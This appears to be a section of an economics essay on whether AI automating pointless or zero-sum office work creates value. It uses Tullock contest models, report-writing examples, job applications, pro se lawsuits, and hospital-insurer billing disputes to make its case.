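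The study shows what people would like AI to do, but not what AI does best, because nobody tested an AI on the tasks. Some of the tasks that people rated as most pointless are useful, such as processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. A borrower gets no loan until someone processes the application. The ratings may largely reflect how repetitive a task is. Ghia and colleagues warn that a task can feel pointless and still matter, for example because it keeps an organisation accountable.

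A second study of the same workers and tasks points the other way. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used patents to estimate which tasks AI is likely to affect. Workers associated those tasks more with happiness and freedom to decide how to work, and the less affected tasks more with relationships and meeting people in person. The main analysis used an AI model to imitate workers' ratings of 10,131 tasks, which is a weak basis by itself, but the human ratings showed nearly the same pattern. The exception was creativity, which was linked to AI-affected tasks only in the model's ratings.

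AI therefore seems able to do many tasks that people enjoy as well as many they would happily give up. Its success in programming and mathematics also makes it hard to argue that AI is mainly good at pointless work.

### The hours that automation frees

Even if AI did only pointless work, it could still be valuable, because it would give people back their time. Suppose a department writes ten reports a month that nobody needs. Each takes ten hours to write, and four colleagues spend 15 minutes each skimming it. If AI cuts the writing time to two hours per report, including instructions and checks, the total falls from 110 hours a month to 30.

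The department saves 80 hours a month. If an hour of its time is worth $100 in other uses, the gain is $8,000 a month, even though the reports are still worthless. The gain would be the same if the reports were indispensable, because AI would save the same 80 hours. As long as the amount of work stays the same, the gain depends on the time saved, not on what the work is worth. This is a flaw in the argument that doing pointless work faster yields little value.

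The department would save all 110 hours by scrapping the reports. AI may make that less likely, because people rarely fight to abolish a task that takes two hours. Automating reports can still make sense, but managers could first ask whether anyone needs them.

The freed hours also have to go to something better. They might go to checking what AI produces, and the economist David Autor told Goldberg that people who "babysit" AI will be "bored silly". If AI takes over a whole job, the worker loses the salary. Kelly Eden, a magazine writer, earned 50 cents a word drafting emails for the owner of a chocolate company until he switched to ChatGPT. The economist Simon Johnson worries about losing even pointless office jobs, because positions such as secretary and paralegal have helped many people into the middle class.

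Society can afford to help these people, because it loses nothing when a truly pointless job ends. The employer could keep paying the same salary for no work and be no worse off. But employers won't do that, so they keep the gain unless the worker finds another job or the government intervenes. Graeber favoured a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

### When cheaper reports lead to more reports

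The freed hours can vanish if cheaper reports lead people to demand more of them. The table continues the department's example.

| Reports per month | Hours writing | Hours skimming | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, before AI | 100 | 10 | 110 | – |
| 10, with AI | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 30, with AI | 60 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| 50, with AI | 100 | 50 | 150 | −40 |

The department loses time from the 37th report onwards. This is the Jevons paradox again, but with a worse result than in the contract firm. When clients order more contract reviews at a lower price, each additional review is worth at least its price to someone. The department's additional reports are worth nothing, so they only reduce the time saved and eventually turn the saving into a loss.

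Demand for reports could easily grow this much, because the person who asks for a report usually doesn't have to write it. A manager can ask for a weekly update instead of a monthly one in a minute, but the staff then spend hours producing it. They could reasonably complain when a report took ten hours, but that is harder when it takes two. Regulators are in the same position as the manager, and Chang, in an essay on legal work, expected legislators to write more rules once compliance got cheaper.

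There is a little evidence that AI adds office work as well as removing it, though it doesn't concern the demand for reports. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed eight master's students at an elite French university for seven months while they did internships, research and consulting. AI took over some of their repetitive tasks, but their work shifted towards handling its output. Prompting and correcting the AI also added small, scattered tasks that disrupted their routines. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the pattern fits the Danish study, in which some chatbot users took on new tasks such as reviewing AI's output. Eurofound also found that new technology is more likely to create tasks for European workers than to remove them.

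The time AI saves is most likely to stay saved when something outside the office fixes the amount of work. If the law requires one set of accounts a year, a company won't file more because they have become cheaper to prepare, unless the law changes. Internal reports, presentations and status updates have no such limit. Wang expects engineers to find new ways of impressing their bosses if AI takes over the pointless projects.

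The result is much worse if the work harms people. Suppose a telemarketer makes 100 unwanted calls a day, and each wastes 30 seconds of someone's time, or 50 minutes in total. If AI could make 10,000 calls a day for the same money, it would save the telemarketer eight hours of work but waste 83 hours of other people's time.

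## Competition that cancels out the gain

In some office work, one party gains roughly what another loses. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case fight over the same damages, and applicants compete for the same vacancy. Toothpaste makers advertise to people who will brush as often as before, lobbyists argue for and against the same bill, and some traders race to act on the same news. Economists call these situations contests, which Corchón describes in *The theory of contests* as cases in which people fight over property rights instead of trading.

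People in contests often find their work meaningful, unlike the people in Graeber's pointless jobs. *The Zero-Sum Economy*, a Project Syndicate essay by Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, gives the example of a charity fundraiser who wins donations that would otherwise have gone to another charity with an equally passionate fundraiser. Contests can also include useful work. A lawyer may help a court reach the right decision, and a degree teaches students as well as ranking them for employers.

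### Tullock's contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model. Rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to their share of the total effort. A rival who puts in x units of effort, when everyone else puts in X units between them, expects to gain

V × x / (x + X) − c × x

where c is the cost of a unit of effort. One more unit raises the expected prize by V × X / (x + X)², so the rival adds effort until that equals c. If there are n equal rivals, X is (n − 1) × x, and each chooses

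x = V(n − 1) / (n²c)

Multiplying by n and c gives the total spending, V(n − 1) / n. This total doesn't depend on the cost of effort, so making effort cheaper doesn't reduce what the rivals spend.

Suppose two companies, A and B, dispute V = $100,000, and a page of legal argument costs c = $1,000 in lawyers' time. Each company then pays for 25 pages, and together they spend $50,000. If AI halves the cost of a page, each pays for 50 pages, they still spend $50,000 together, and each still has an even chance of winning.

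| Who uses AI | Pages from A | Pages from B | Total spending | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Only A | 44 | 22 | $44,400 | $44,400 | $11,100 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Company A gains $19,400 by adopting AI first, and Company B then gains $13,900 by following. If the software costs each of them $5,000, both will buy it and end up $5,000 worse off than if neither had.

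### A rebound of exactly 100 per cent

If lawyers' time is the only cost, the two companies use as many hours of it as before, although each page takes half as long. The rebound is therefore exactly 100 per cent, and employment is the same as in an ordinary market where the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 1. But customers gained $6,930 a week when the price of a lease check halved and ε was 1, whereas the two companies get 50 more pages between them and gain nothing. The Jevons argument can thus be nearly right about jobs in a contest without showing that anyone benefits.

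This result holds only if both sides get the tool, the prize stays the same, and the additional pages have no value of their own, such as helping the judge. The model also assumes that every page costs the same. If cost instead rose with the square of effort, because the best arguments come first, the two companies would spend $25,000 in total, and cheaper effort still wouldn't reduce that.

Two rivals together spend effort worth half the prize, five spend 80 per cent and ten spend 90 per cent, so making it easier to compete can increase the waste if it attracts more people. Rivals who act in turn may waste more than those who act at the same time. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), five to ten rivals acting in turn use up nearly the whole prize.

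In some other contests, lowering the cost of effort makes things worse by raising total spending. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a contest with many rivals, where both effort and luck affect who wins and the cost rises with the square of effort. If the cost of any given level of effort halves, everyone tries twice as hard and total spending doubles.

### Turner's farmers

Turner (2018), in *Capitalism in the age of robots*, argues that automation itself moves people into contests. He imagines 100 farmers who produce 100 units of food. Their productivity doubles, so 50 can grow the same amount. If the other 50 go to work in factories and are just as productive, the economy's output doubles. If instead 25 become criminals and 25 become police officers who protect the farmers from them, people have no more food than before and gain nothing else they want.

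GDP still rises in the second case, because national accounts generally leave out crime but value policing at what it costs to provide. If police officers earn as much as the remaining farmers, GDP rises by 50 per cent while welfare stays the same.

Turner applies this to a whole economy in which every activity becomes 2 per cent more productive each year. He assumes that zero-sum work grows from 20 to 30 per cent of activity over 25 years and that GDP includes half of that work.

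| | Growth per year | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity within each activity | 2 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Measured productivity | 1.77 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Output that improves welfare | 1.46 per cent | 44 per cent |

People would still become much better off, but nearly a third of the potential gain would be lost. Turner chose the shares of 20 and 30 per cent for illustration, and he says the true share is hard to measure. He notes that finance and business services grew from 15 to 18 per cent of American jobs in 20 years. That is weak evidence, because those industries also do plenty of useful work.

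Turner also expects top lawyers to be safer from automation than people who make things. Households want only so many washing machines, but if AI finds every relevant precedent in seconds, both sides can research each case more intensively. Senior lawyers could keep their jobs and incomes even if AI takes over juniors' searches.

Tullock's model supports Turner on this point, but in it total spending on a contest never exceeds the value of the prize, however many people join. Zero-sum work can therefore keep growing only if more money is at stake or people find new things to fight over. Turner thinks they will, because people compete for status and for scarce things like well-located homes, and richer people have more to spend on both. He considers it less likely, given human nature, that they will take more leisure instead.

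### Cover letters that tell employers less

Job applications are a contest in which applicants' effort has been useful. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. An employer there receives about 60 applications within minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it.

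Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, a large effect given that most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring, because workers who tailored their proposals were also more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less effort.

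Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before language models, but without proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 per cent. The total loss is small partly because workers no longer spend time writing proposals and less able workers cost less to hire. The simulation may overstate the harm if employers can still learn something from proposals or find other ways to judge applicants.

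*Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve the cover letters of weaker applicants most. This doesn't get applicants more interviews, because the improvement is mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, report that since ChatGPT came out, Upwork clients have given less weight to workers' profiles and more to their prices in job categories more exposed to AI.

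Cheap writing doesn't have to make letters less informative. In a model by Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, people show their ability by doing something that is easier for able people, and the share of the benefit they waste is

β / (β + σ)

where β measures how fast the reward rises with perceived ability, and σ how much easier the task gets as ability rises. If both are 1, people waste half of the benefit. Making the task easier for everyone in the same proportion changes nothing, but if AI reduces the advantage of able people and σ falls to 0.5, they waste two thirds.

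AI could also increase that advantage. In Empiricrafting's interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either flatten the differences between applicants or reveal skill more sharply, depending on the conditions. According to Frankel and Kartik, the information can be a net benefit to society when people differ a lot, because employers can then match them to suitable jobs. On Freelancer.com, employers valued a worker at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th, so losing information about ability matters.

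### Lawsuits without lawyers

AI has made it much easier for people to go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 per cent from 2005 to 2022 and 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, even after allowing for earlier trends.

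Shah and Levy can't prove that AI caused the rise in filings by people without a lawyer. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says economic hardship may also drive people to court without a lawyer. Such filings rose by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. But the recent rise is about six times as large and took only three years. It also came mostly in simple types of case, such as civil rights complaints, and hardly at all in complex ones, such as patent disputes. A detector found AI-written text in 1 per cent of a random sample of complaints from 2023 and 18 per cent from early 2026, though the sample included complaints by lawyers.

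The parties in these cases seem to be competing with each other. By mid-2025, cases in which one side had no lawyer averaged 23.3 court filings, orders and other entries in their first 180 days, up 38 per cent from before AI. Cases with lawyers on both sides averaged 22.5, up 23 per cent. Courts didn't resolve cases any faster, and the mix of outcomes hardly changed.

Lower costs can still help the weaker side. Suppose a worker claims $100,000 from a former employer, and an equally persuasive page costs the employer $1,000 but the worker $4,000. In Tullock's model, each spends $16,000 and the worker has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If AI cuts the worker's cost to $1,000 a page, each spends $25,000 and the worker's chance rises to 50 per cent. Together they spend $18,000 more, but that may be worth it for a fairer result if the worker is in the right.

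There is some evidence of such a benefit in the courts. Among cases that people pursued without a lawyer and that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of these people probably had valid claims that they would otherwise have dropped. But the share of these cases that ended in a clear win for the person without a lawyer stayed below 1 per cent.

Tullock's model leaves out the people who judge the contest. Congress sets the number of federal judges, and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions. Entries per court from cases without a lawyer have risen by 158 per cent, so these cases probably take more of the judges' time.

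Editors face the same problem. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them written by AI, and temporarily stopped accepting new ones. If an editor spends five minutes on each story, reading 500 takes about 42 hours and reading 2,500 takes about 208, but the magazine still has room for the same number of stories. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a similar surge in applications for research funding. Public consultations are also vulnerable, because a lobby group can now send thousands of differently worded letters for almost nothing.

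### Hospitals against insurers

American hospitals and health insurers both use AI in disputes over payment. Insurers often require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorisation, before treating a patient. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) report on a workshop with people from both sides, says each round of paperwork costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30. AI can now write the request, assess it and draft the appeal. Participants described "bot wars", in which automated replies multiply the messages about a single request. PHTI concludes that AI has not reduced the total cost to the system.

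The other dispute is over billing. Insurers pay more for complex cases, and AI tools that record consultations help doctors document the complexity. PHTI cites one hospital system where such a tool raised revenue by an average of $1,004 a month for each doctor or other provider. PHTI estimates that these tools save each doctor only about two hours a year.

Insurers say that hospitals are charging for illness they don't treat. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) reports that the tenth of hospitals with the highest rates coded about 47 per cent of admissions as complex in April 2022 and almost 60 per cent in March 2025. Fortune (2026) reports from the same insurers' research that the share of maternity admissions with a diagnosis of anaemia rose from 4 to 12.3 per cent, while blood transfusions barely increased. An audit of the hospital system with the steepest rise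 found that fewer than a fifth of the cases met the clinical criteria.

BCBSA, the association of Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimates that AI-enabled coding may have added about $2.3 billion to health spending, though DHInsights points out that the research doesn't identify which AI tools the hospitals used. The American Hospital Association (AHA) replies in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients have become sicker, citing a 5 per cent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the standard index of how ill hospital patients are. This is weak evidence, because the index depends on the codes that hospitals assign. AHA, which has money at stake just as BCBSA does, also says that insurers use automated tools to cut payments without reading the records, which forces hospitals into costly appeals.

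If hospitals bill $2.3 billion more for the same care, that money moves from insurers and the people who pay premiums to hospitals. Society as a whole is worse off only by the staff time and computation that the two sides spend on the dispute and any harm that delays cause patients. Better records could even be useful if they direct money to sicker patients.

UnitedHealth, an insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and HCA, a hospital company, expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Some of these savings are probably real, but their sum would overstate the gain to society if part of one company's saving is another's loss. Tim Noel, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, expects AI's effect on bills to level off, according to Becker's *UnitedHealthcare CEO*. That is plausible, because there is a limit to how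 ill a hospital can say a patient is, but bills could then stay at the higher level.

### When AI settles disputes

AI can reduce conflict when doctors and insurers disagree because information is missing. PHTI gives the example of a doctor who requests 18 sessions of physiotherapy when the standard is 12. A tool could point this out during the appointment, offer immediate approval for 12 and list what the insurer needs to see before approving more. In one pilot, a system that checked requests in real time cut appeals by 88 per cent and denials caused by missing information by 68 per cent. The company that sells the system reported these figures, and the pilot covered only a narrow set of requests.

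This would be hard to extend to all treatments, because insurers have different rules. Four large American insurers between them require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3 per cent of these. From January 2027, a federal regulation will require many insurers to share their rules electronically. That would help doctors follow the rules, but it wouldn't settle cases in which the insurer and the doctor disagree about what the patient needs.

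Easier appeals could also correct mistakes. Patients and doctors appeal only 12 per cent of the denials by Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the American public insurance scheme, and 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the strongest cases first, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. But if even a third of the remaining denials were wrong, AI that made appealing easy could get many people treatment they are entitled to. Recorded disputes would rise, although patients would be better off.

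### Fees, caps and smaller prizes

A fee can deter people who would enter a contest only because AI has made it cheap. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, so someone with a 20 per cent chance of winning has no financial reason to sue for less than $2,025, even if AI writes the complaint for free. But the fee would also deter someone with a 90 per cent chance of winning $400. It especially hurts poor people, who could benefit most from cheap legal help. Unlike the lawyers' time, the fee isn't wasted, because the court can spend it on handling cases.

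Reducing the prize also lowers total spending in Tullock's model, because spending is proportional to the prize's value, V. Most participants in PHTI's workshop supported changing the prices of medical services to offset AI-driven billing. PHTI also suggests requiring hospitals to disclose when they use AI to code bills. Some insurers have instead cut payments across the board, which hurts clinics that never adopted the tools. These clinics tend to be small, rural or independent.

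Turner supports limits on American injury lawsuits and thinks taxes on financial trading might be useful, but he doubts such policies can do much about zero-sum work overall. People will always disagree about how to divide resources, and he would rather live in a society where they can compete over ideas and brands than in one where they can't. Shah and Levy suggest expanding the courts' capacity, for example by letting judges use AI or sending simple cases to specialised courts. This would shorten queues but might also encourage more people to sue.

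A cap on effort is the most direct way to turn faster work into a saving. If the court allows each of the two companies 25 pages, and AI halves the cost of a page, they spend $25,000 instead of $50,000 and their chances of winning stay equal. The cap works only if it covers whatever the companies compete on. Otherwise each could spend the saving on AI agents that test hundreds of versions of its 25 pages, and the companies would spend as much as before for the same chances.
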